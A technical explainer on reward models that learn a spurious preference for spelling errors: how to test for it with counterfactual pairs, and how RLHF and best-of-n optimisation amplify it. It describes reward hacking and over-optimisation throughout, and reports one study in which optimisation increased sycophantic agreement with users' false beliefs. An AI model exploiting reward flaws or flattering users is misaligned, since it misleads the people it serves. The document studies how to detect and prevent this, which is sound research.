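### OpenAI's blind test of edited summaries

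Stiennon and colleagues used summaries edited by their labellers to test how well people and reward models recognise improvements. Reddit users wrote some of the original summaries, and the project's imitation-trained models wrote others. A different labeller then compared each edited summary with its original without knowing which was which (*blind rating*).

| Kind of edit | Labellers prefer the edit | 6.7B reward model prefers it | 1.3B reward model prefers it |
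|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Made it longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% | 81.2% |

A second reader judged most edits to be improvements, but an automatic label would have contradicted that reader 14.4% of the time, and 23.8% when the edit shortened the summary. Some of those contradictions reflect noise in the second reader's judgement, since labellers in this project often disagreed about ordinary pairs too.

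The larger reward model seems nearly as good as a person on average, but it has difficulty with edits that shortened a summary. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits did so, so a reward model that simply favoured added text would do well on the test overall.

The 6.7B model's agreement with individual labellers is another reason for caution. If the model and the labellers had preferred edits at the rates in the table but independently of each other, they would have agreed on about 74% of pairs by chance. They agreed on 76.7%. Both figures are about 80% for edits that lengthened the summary, but for edits that shortened it, agreement was 65.5% against the 58% expected by chance. These calculations are approximate because the published agreement rates leave out comparisons that labellers marked as uncertain. They suggest that the model usually preferred edits, as people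 did, but was poor at identifying the edits that people thought had failed.

This matters for spelling because the editors in Beemo mostly cut text. If a reward model has trouble recognising improvements made by cutting, the lead in the earlier table will be small, and a typing error will have more influence on the fit. OpenAI's results don't show this effect. The project used its edits only for testing, and the listed sources of its training comparisons include no edits.

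### Four ways to collect the comparisons

Developers who have paid for edits can choose what to compare them with and who picks the winner. The table below keeps the worked example's 8,000 comparisons between model samples and changes only the other 2,000. For the blind ratings, we assume that raters prefer an edit 85.6% of the time when spelling is equal, as in OpenAI's overall result, and that they dislike errors as much as before. We add these two preferences on the Bradley–Terry scale.

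| The 2,000 comparisons | Pairs with an error on one side, out of 10,000 | Won by the text with the error | Fitted weight, spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model samples, rater chooses | 198 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Edit against original, edit always wins | 472 | 73% | +0.99 |
| Edit against original, blind rater chooses | 472 | 55% | +0.22 |
| Edit against edit, rater chooses | 668 | 30% | −0.85 |

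Pairing two model samples removes the provenance problem, because a model generated both texts. However, the reward model is then trained on nothing better than the policy can already write. The samples also contain few spelling errors, so the reward model learns to penalise them from only 198 pairs.

Automatic labels require the least work because nobody has to judge the edited answer. They are also the only option in the table that always records a failed edit as an improvement.

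Blind rating catches many failed edits and lets a rater reject an edit because of its typing errors. It reduces the weight on errors from +0.99 to +0.22 but doesn't make it negative, because the edits are usually better and raters usually choose them despite their errors. Hiding who wrote each version doesn't remove this correlation, and a typo may still let a rater guess which version was edited. Blind labels help more when the reward model can recognise the improvement. Under the example's assumptions, a model that measured both the improvement and the spelling would recover the raters' true weight of −0.85 from blind labels, with a finite lead of about 1.8 points for the edit. With automatic labels, it would approach that weight only as the lead grew without limit.

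When raters compare two people's edits of the same answer, both texts have the same provenance and errors are common. With 668 informative pairs, the estimate of how much raters dislike misspelling has just over half the sampling error it has with model samples alone. But 2,000 such comparisons require 4,000 edits as well as the ratings. They also never compare an edit with the text it improved, so they give the reward model no direct evidence that the edits are better than what the policy writes. The edits were collected to provide that evidence.

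## Testing a reward model for a preference for spelling errors

To check whether a reward model prefers spelling errors, a tester can misspell a few words in a correctly spelled completion and see whether the score goes up. The original and the misspelled copy form a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one completion that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Spelling suits this kind of test because changing a few letters leaves the content and layout unchanged.

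### Running the test

The test needs the reward model, a few hundred prompts and a short script.

1. Choose at least 100 prompts from each kind of task the policy will handle, such as advice, factual questions, summaries and formal letters. Take one completion for each prompt from the policy and correct any errors in it.
2. Make several misspelled copies of each completion, one with a single error and others with errors in 2%, 10% and 30% of the words.
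3. Leave the prompt alone, along with any names, numbers, quotations and code. Discard an error that produces another real word, since typing "now" for "not" changes the meaning.
4. Score every version with the same prompt, and subtract the clean score from the misspelled one.
5. For each kind of task and each error rate, report the *win rate* (the share of pairs in which the misspelled version scored higher) and the average difference in score.

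The copies with a single error are the most important to check. If editors leave one mistake in every few hundred words, their work will include good answers with one typo but hardly any with thirty. A reward model trained on that work could favour the occasional typo and still give a low score to a page full of them, and averaging over error rates would hide this preference.

The win rate and the average difference can favour different versions. Suppose the misspelled version wins 224 pairs by 0.3 points each and loses 176 by 0.5 points each. It wins 56% of the time, but its average score is 0.05 points lower. Best-of-n depends only on which version ranks higher, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gap. Scales differ between reward models, so a tester comparing several should divide each gap by the typical difference between two ordinary completions to the same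 prompt.

### When the misspelled version wins 224 of 400 pairs

If spelling had no effect on the ranking, each version would win about half the pairs. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the win rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 56% is 2.4 standard errors above half. Chance alone would produce a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 61%, so there is probably a preference, but it could be very slight or fairly strong.

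This calculation assumes 400 separate prompts. Suppose the tester instead made four misspelled copies of each of 100 completions, and results for copies of the same completion had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would rise to about 4 points, and 56% would be only 1.5 standard errors above chance.

A reward model might also score misspelled text higher because it favours longer or more unusual text, since a misspelled word usually takes more tokens than the correct one. To check, the tester can replace the same words with rare but correctly spelled synonyms that use about as many tokens as the misspellings. If the synonyms raise the score just as much, misspelling isn't the cause.

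Even a 50% win rate for the misspelled versions could be a fault, because people generally dislike spelling errors and a reward model that had learned their preferences would usually score those versions lower. Blind ratings of some of the pairs would show how often the misspelled version should lose. If raters choose the clean version 85% of the time and the reward model scores it higher 44% of the time, the model is 41 points below the raters, though only 6 points below an even split.

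Spelling errors can have almost no effect on an automatic scorer's results. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that errors in up to about 30% of characters had very small or negligible effects on the scores from a system built on a language model, and that a small effect appeared at 35%. If each character has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, only about one in six five-letter words is free of errors. This tolerance may be useful when a test isn't meant to measure spelling, but a reward model with the same tolerance would do little to discourage misspelling.

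### Preferences that an average hides

A reward model may favour errors only where its training data linked them to good answers, such as in casual messages. The following invented results come from 400 pairs with an overall win rate of exactly 50%.

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Misspelled version wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual messages | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Everything else | 320 | 144 | 45% |
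| All | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The preference for errors in casual messages is 3.6 standard errors above chance, but a slight preference for correct spelling elsewhere cancels it out. The 224 wins in the earlier example could also be 76 wins in 100 advice prompts and 148 in the other 300, where the reward model would be close to neutral.

A preference that appears only on a rare kind of prompt is harder still to detect. OpenAI traced two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a personality that produced 2.5% of its responses. Suppose a reward model preferred misspelled text 90% of the time on 2.5% of prompts and had no preference on the rest. Misspelled text would win 51% of comparisons overall, and a test would need about 14,400 pairs for that rate to be 2.4 standard errors above chance. Fifty pairs from the affected prompts would be enough, because the expected 45 wins would be 5.7 standard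 errors above chance.

Testing each kind of prompt separately creates more chances for a false alarm. Four kinds of task at four error rates give sixteen results. If the results were independent and the reward model had no preference, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would still be better than even. A tester who finds one surprising result should therefore repeat the test on new prompts of the same kind.

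### Why a high accuracy score can miss the fault

Developers normally check a reward model on held-out comparisons, which they set aside before training. If these come from the same collection as the training data, they can share its accidental patterns. In the worked example with automatic labels for hand-edited answers, 472 of 10,000 pairs had a spelling error in only one answer, and the misspelled answer was labelled better in 345 of them. On a similar held-out set, a reward model that always favoured the misspelled answer in those pairs would predict 345 labels correctly, while one that always favoured the clean answer would predict only 127. If the two models did equally well on the other pairs, the faulty model's overall accuracy would be 2.2 percentage points higher.

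Held-out comparisons without this pattern barely help to detect the preference, because few of them involve spelling. In the example, 158 of the 8,000 comparisons between two model samples had a spelling error in only one sample, and raters chose the clean text in 111 of those. Favouring the error in all 158 would make overall accuracy only 0.8 points lower than favouring the clean text in all of them, and developers could easily overlook that difference.

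RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, contains an accidental pattern of this kind. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that in RewardBench's mathematics problems, every preferred solution puts the final answer in a typeset box, while every rejected one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". They swapped the two formats and left the reasoning alone. Nine of the ten reward models they tested became less accurate, and one model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones, so part of the original accuracy had come from recognising the format.

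### Inserting errors by rule or by rewriting

A script that swaps or replaces letters changes nothing except the spelling, but its errors may not look like the ones people make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares a rule-based generator designed to imitate real typos with a simpler random one. In English, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled the imitation typos natural nearly twice as often as the random ones. Both kinds looked less natural as the error rate rose, which is another reason to test low rates.

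The rule used to introduce spelling errors affects the results. Wu and colleagues replaced letters either with random letters or with neighbouring keys on the keyboard. Eight of their ten reward models ranked answers less accurately under either rule, and all eight lost more accuracy with random letters. For a reward model that may have learned from hand-edited answers, the most relevant errors are the ones the editors made. Comparing the editors' drafts with the proofread versions would provide a list of these errors.

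A tester could instead ask a language model to add spelling errors to the completion and change nothing else. But language models often change other things too. In experiments for *RATE*, GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when the researchers had asked it to change something unrelated. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of the intended and unwanted changes.

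*RATE* corrects for this by rewriting twice. The researchers demonstrated the method on film reviews, testing whether beginning with a vowel changed a review's score. They expected no effect, but deliberately added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One started "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two versions would suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The two rewrites have the same spelling, so comparing their scores correctly shows that the vowel had no effect.

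Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of completion y that has the feature under test and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. For a completion that starts without the feature, the estimate is

effect = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The estimator averages this difference over many completions. The researchers added typos to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added typos to more of the words in these reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice each cost about $60.

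The proof that the double rewrite works relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must follow the same distribution whether it is adding the feature or removing it, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption may not hold for spelling, because a model told to add typos may also make the tone chattier, while one told to remove them may polish the grammar. A rule that inserts misspellings is therefore better for testing spelling itself. The double rewrite is more useful for features that no simple rule can insert, such as a casual tone. Running both tests would help show whether a reward model favours misspellings or the informal writing that often contains them.

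### Hand-built checks on summaries

In their 2020 work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues built pairs of completions in which one should score lower. To make the worse completion, they reversed the roles of the people in a summary, shuffled its sentences, repeated the post's title twice, or added "What should I do?" to the end of a user's summary. The reward models were sensitive to reversed roles and shuffled sentences, but sometimes gave a higher score to the repeated title or the added question.

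None of these checks involved spelling, but the added question resembles the over-optimised summaries that ended with "pls halp". Developers could have seen from the check that a policy might learn to end its summaries with pleas for help. The check doesn't prove that this preference caused the habit, because those summaries were optimised against an earlier reward model.

### Typing errors in the prompt and both answers

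Wu and colleagues tested typing errors more systematically, as part of a set of 28 changes to RewardBench. They altered characters in the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together. One version swapped neighbouring letters in half of the words, while others replaced, inserted or deleted a letter in 30% of them. They measured how often each reward model still ranked the preferred answer higher. These are some of the results for neighbouring-key errors, excluding mathematics and code.

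| Reward model | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 83% | 66% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 87% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85% | 84% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75% | 81% |

These figures don't show whether errors raised or lowered the scores. If errors added two points to every answer, or took two off, the ranking and the accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy falls only when errors affect the two answers differently, or when a misspelled prompt changes how the reward model judges them. Wu and colleagues also found that some of their 28 changes barely affected accuracy but moved the scores a great deal. To test for a preference, one would have to keep the prompt free of errors and misspell only one of two otherwise identical answers.

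They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase by adding a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two scores. On ordinary chat, the changes then lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points instead of 15.3, although the training had used only paraphrases. But accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Applying the same penalty to clean and misspelled copies of an answer should shrink a preference for errors, but it would equally shrink a justified dislike of them.

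### Typing errors in the prompt only

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models and put typing errors only in the prompt. They reasoned that well-trained language models rarely make typos, so they altered the answers in other ways, such as using synonyms, adding length and translating the text. That is reasonable for ordinary text, but it leaves out cases where optimisation itself teaches the policy to misspell.

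They measured the reward model's *confidence*, which is the probability it gives to the preferred answer under the Bradley–Terry formula. For each comparison, they subtracted the confidence with a noisy prompt from the confidence with a clean one. They then used a permutation test to check whether the average drop could be due to chance. If typing errors have no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the flipped data give a test statistic at least as large as the real one. Someone testing for a spelling preference could use the same method on the average difference in score.

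On chat prompts, typing errors significantly reduced the confidence of 11 of the 26 models, by 0.20 to 0.39 standard deviations of the paired differences. The gap between the two answers' scores tended to shrink, which could happen with either score rising or falling. The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only drops in confidence. It could not flag Qwen3-8B, whose confidence rose by 0.30 standard deviations, a larger change than six of the eleven significant drops. A test for a spelling preference has to be two-sided, because the worrying result is an increase in score.

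Across all ten kinds of change, the reward models were fairly stable on mathematics and code but much less so on chat and safety questions. The model from *RATE*'s typo experiment, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, did very well on code and badly on safety. A tester who used only coding prompts could therefore miss a weakness that appears on other tasks.

Zang and colleagues then tested whether these weaknesses carry over into training. They trained two policies against each of ten reward models, one under normal conditions and one with noisy prompts and stylistic changes to the answers, and used GPT-5 to compare the two. The weaker the reward model was in the audit, the worse the policy trained with these changes did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they chose five models with low measured risk and five with high risk, which tends to produce a stronger correlation than a random selection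 would. The training also combined several kinds of change, so the result doesn't show how much typing errors contributed.

### Other surface features in the answer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is a closer precedent for a spelling test because the researchers edited only the answer and compared reward models with people. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, but not spelling. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used *RATE*'s double rewrite to make a pair of answers to each question that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

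They report two measures. *Skew*, the win rate above, is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. Overall, models preferred the answer with more of the feature in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the majority in 39.4%.

High skew was not always a fault. Reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists nearly as much, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half. A spelling test without human ratings couldn't show whether people share a model's preference, although people are much less likely to favour typos than lists.

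The training data explain part of the pattern. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference compared with the reward models' strong one. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated with being chosen at +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people judging the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models can exaggerate small imbalances in their data, but they didn't retrain a model without the imbalance to see whether the preference disappeared.

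To correct this, they created comparisons in which the answer with the feature loses. They took pairs where neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

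Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models' preference for lists had already been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery weaker, so training against those features overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure a reward model's preference for misspelling before training against it, and repeat the test with human ratings afterwards.

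### Dialect is not misspelling

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) compares how reward models score paired texts in African American Language and mainstream American English, and reports that they frequently prefer the mainstream version. This counts against the idea that reward models generally favour text that departs from standard English. If one does favour misspellings, its particular training data is the more likely cause.

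The result can't replace a spelling test, though, because a dialect has its own grammar and its features are not errors. In African American Language, "she be working" means that she works regularly. "She is wokring" contains a typo in any dialect, one its writer would want to correct. A reward model could penalise the dialect sentence and still favour the misspelled one.

Testers should distinguish typing errors from dialect spellings. A spellchecker built for mainstream English may count dialect words as mistakes, so using one to find errors could confuse a preference for typos with the treatment of a dialect. A good test set would include completions written in a dialect, with typing errors inserted by the same rule as in the other completions. Testers should also compare dialect and mainstream versions directly, because training a reward model to penalise all unusual spellings could make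 its bias against dialect worse.

### Looking for the preference in scores and internal features

Regression offers a quick check that needs no new text. A developer labels existing completions for features such as spelling errors, length, accuracy and tone, then fits a model that predicts the reward score from all of them:

score = a + b₁ × (has a spelling error) + b₂ × length + b₃ × accuracy + …

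The coefficient b₁ estimates how much higher a misspelled answer scores than a correctly spelled one with the same values for the other features. Coefficients like this are sometimes called *feature imprints*. The method can cover a whole dataset and many features at once, so it is a good way to decide which features to test more carefully.

The regression can adjust only for features someone has labelled. If misspelled answers are also more personal or more concise, and nobody has labelled those features, b₁ will include their effect as well as that of spelling. A positive b₁ is therefore a reason to build counterfactual pairs, and a value near zero doesn't rule out a preference on one kind of prompt.

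Researchers can also look inside the reward model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies this technique to reward models.

A researcher would run the clean and misspelled versions of each text through the reward model and use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that activate differently. They could then reset one of those features in the misspelled version to its clean value and recalculate the score. If misspelling had raised the score by 0.4 and the reset lowered it by 0.3, that feature would account for about three-quarters of the gap. Other texts that activate the feature might show whether it responds to wrong letters, to casual writing, or more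 broadly to text that looks as if a person typed it. The researcher would still need to test that interpretation on new counterfactual pairs, because sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity only approximately and one feature can mix several ideas.

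## How optimisation multiplies a small preference

In the worked example with automatic labels, the reward model scored a misspelled answer 0.99 points higher than an otherwise equal answer with no spelling errors. This hardly matters before training, because a language model seldom misspells anything. But when a developer optimises a policy against the scores, the probability of each completion changes exponentially with its score, so a one-point gap can make a rare error common.

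### The odds of an error after training

For one prompt x, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to completion y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The policy then maximises the average, over its completions, of the score with its KL penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z,

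where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π from π*).

The policy can't affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This reweighting is called *exponential tilting*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) builds on the same result, although its β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

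To see what tilting does to spelling, suppose the score is the sum of two parts: w points if the completion contains an error, and everything else. Suppose also that "everything else" has the same distribution in the reference model's misspelled and clean completions. Its contribution then cancels when the probability of an error is divided by the probability of no error, which leaves

odds of an error after training = odds before × exp(w / β).

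If 1% of the reference model's completions contain an error, the odds of an error before training are 1 to 99. The table shows the formula's results for three weights from the earlier example, which used invented error rates and assumed that the reward depended only on spelling.

| Weight on an error | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.99 (edits labelled automatically) | 2.6% | 59% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
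| +0.22 (edits rated blind) | 1.2% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 45% |
| −0.85 (raters' own dislike of errors) | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

With a weight of w = 0.99, the error rate rises abruptly from about 22% at β = 0.3 to about 88% at β = 0.15. It crosses 50% at β = w / log 99, or about 0.22. At the same settings, a reward model that had learned the raters' real preference would almost eliminate errors.

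The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because a fairly common error can spread to every completion without adding much divergence. Taking a property from 1% of completions to all of them adds at most log 100, or 4.6, to the KL divergence, which is well below the 14 and 18 that the final Reddit policies reached.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may stop well short of. The Reddit runs allow a rough check. If the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of s² / (2β²), so halving β should quadruple the divergence. When Stiennon and colleagues lowered β from 0.10 to 0.05, the divergence rose from 3.8 to 19.0, a factor of five, which is close to the expected four. However, matching the actual divergences requires s to be about 0.3 points,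 which seems small. If the real spread was larger, the runs stopped short of the optimum, and a feature's odds would have grown less than the calculation predicts.

The policy also has to produce an error during training before that error can be reinforced. At a starting rate of 1%, a few hundred samples will almost certainly include some. But suppose the reference model writes a particular misspelling only once in a million completions. At β = 0.05, a weight of 0.99 would put that misspelling in 99.7% of completions at the optimum, but the policy might never produce it during training.

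The result depends heavily on whether a second error earns as much as the first. For example, a reference model might make errors independently, with a 1% chance of at least one in a 100-word answer. If only the first error earns 0.99 points, nearly every answer from the optimal policy at β = 0.1 contains exactly one. If every error earns 0.99 points, the odds of misspelling each word grow by the same factor of about 20,000, and the optimal policy misspells two-thirds of its words. With the same reward at β = 0.2, it averages 1.4 errors per answer.

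The spelling test described earlier scores copies with different numbers of errors, so it would show how a particular reward model's score changes with the second error and with the tenth.

The formula also treats every prompt separately. If the reward model favours errors only in casual messages, the formula predicts that errors will become more common only in those messages. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit can spread beyond the prompts that reward it, as OpenAI concluded about the goblins.

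Finally, the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Only the ratio w / β enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that is safe with one reward model may be far too small for another.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can only return a misspelled completion if at least one of the n draws contains an error. If errors occur independently with probability p, the chance of this is

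1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is an upper limit on the error rate after selection. For p = 1%, the limit is 7.7% with 8 draws, 47% with 64, and 99.4% with 512. Sixty-four draws correspond to a KL divergence of only 3.2.

The error rate reaches the limit only if a misspelled completion outscores every clean one. Suppose the weight is 0.99 and the rest of the score varies normally with a standard deviation of 1 point. Best-of-64 then raises the error rate from 1% to about 7%, because a clean completion that is good in other ways usually outscores the misspelled one. Under the same assumptions, a KL-penalised policy with the same divergence would misspell about 10% of its completions.

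Best-of-n can also be written as a reweighting of the reference model. Shapira and colleagues show that if a completion scores at least as high as a share U of the reference model's completions, selection multiplies its probability by n × U^(n−1). With n = 64, the multiplier is 64 for the best completion, 34 for one at the 99th percentile, and almost zero for one at the median. Half of the selected completions come from the top 1.1% of scores, so the error rate after selection depends mostly on how common errors are among those top-scoring completions.

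### Why the highest scores matter

The simple formula for odds assumed that misspelled and clean completions differed only in spelling, but misspelled completions may also be more casual, less careful or more personal. Shapira and colleagues derive a condition that doesn't need this assumption. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of exp(score / β) is higher among completions that show it than among those that don't. The size of the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting rate, so training can't amplify misspelling in a policy that never misspells.

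When β is large, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the condition reduces to comparing the two average scores. When β is small, a few very high scores dominate the average of the exponentials, so the direction of the change can reverse as optimisation gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues give a toy case in which every completion with the unwanted behaviour scores 1, while the others usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. The behaviour spreads under weak optimisation but disappears when optimisation is strong.

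Swapping the roles gives a more worrying result for spelling. Every clean completion now scores 1, while a misspelled one scores 0 in 99% of cases and 3 in the remaining 1%. Before optimisation, 1% of completions contain errors.

| β | Completions with an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 7.4% |
| 0.2 | 69% |

On average, misspelled completions score 0.97 points lower than clean ones, and training at β = 1 would make errors rarer. But at β = 0.2, most of the policy's answers contain an error. The example is artificial, since the scores of clean text also vary and may reach 3 just as often. Still, it shows why an average difference in score isn't enough to predict the result of strong optimisation. A simple additional check is to draw several thousand completions from the reference model, take the top 1% by score, and count the errors in them.

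Shapira and colleagues also trace the average gap back to the comparisons. Only pairs in which exactly one completion shows the behaviour matter, like the pairs with a spelling error on one side in the worked example. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the completion with the behaviour, then average these log-odds over the pairs. This average equals the gap between the mean scores if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly.

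Misspelled text can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose raters choose the misspelled text 60% of the time in 95% of the pairs, but only once in 10,000 in the other 5%, perhaps because those errors change a dosage. The misspelled text wins 57% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.08, so the reward model scores it slightly lower on average.

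Their experiments tested agreement with a user's false belief, one form of *sycophancy*. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that accepted the false belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

They then used best-of-n on answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n increased, the sycophancy rate rose where the average gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. This supports using a measured gap to predict which way behaviour will change, but it doesn't show that the same prediction works for spelling. The answers used to measure the gap were also written on instruction, so they may differ from what a policy would write without such instructions.

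In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) arrives at exponential tilting through economics and asks when it makes people better off. If the score equals the true probability that an answer is acceptable, tilting raises the share of answers above every quality threshold, so any objective that increases with quality improves or stays the same. Gans argues that if the score is wrong, the same tilting can amplify the mistake.

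A policy with only two possible answers illustrates the problem. In 99% of cases it gives a clean answer, which has a true quality of 1, and in the other 1% it gives a misspelled answer, which has a true quality of 0. But the reward model scores the clean answer 0 and the misspelled one 0.99.

| | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
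| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Quality falls from the start here because the responses differ only in a feature that the reward model scores wrongly. Real reward models score many other features correctly, so optimising against them usually improves quality at first.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

In the Reddit project, human ratings rose with light optimisation, then fell as optimisation continued. Stiennon and colleagues found the same problem with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When they used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. Over-optimisation therefore also affects scores that are not learned, and a better score can delay it.

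Human ratings are too expensive to collect for many such curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

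Two formulas fitted the results, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains disappear.

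The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Reinforcement learning also used much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A divergence of 10 can therefore mean light optimisation with one method and severe over-optimisation with the other.

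Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and lost their gains more slowly, and b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. In the Reddit project, doubling the data had raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size had raised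 it by about 1.8.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that a more capable policy exploits a reward model's mistakes sooner.

These experiments leave out the kind of flaw that automatic labels for hand-edited answers would introduce. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so every loss comes from the proxy's failure to reproduce them. If the labels favoured misspelled text, the errors would raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't capture differences between the labels and what people want.

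Direct preference methods such as DPO show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by GPT-4's judgements and finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

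*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why gains come so slowly. It treats the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and proves that a policy with KL divergence K can't improve average quality by more than s × √(2K), however good its reward model is. At K = 3.2, the limit is about 2.5 standard deviations, and perfect selection from 64 draws achieves about 2.3.

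Their theory sets a second limit, which depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Together, the limits make the achievable gain grow roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Further optimisation therefore stops helping once it has used all the information in the comparisons. Adding comparisons raises the second limit slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only about 40%.

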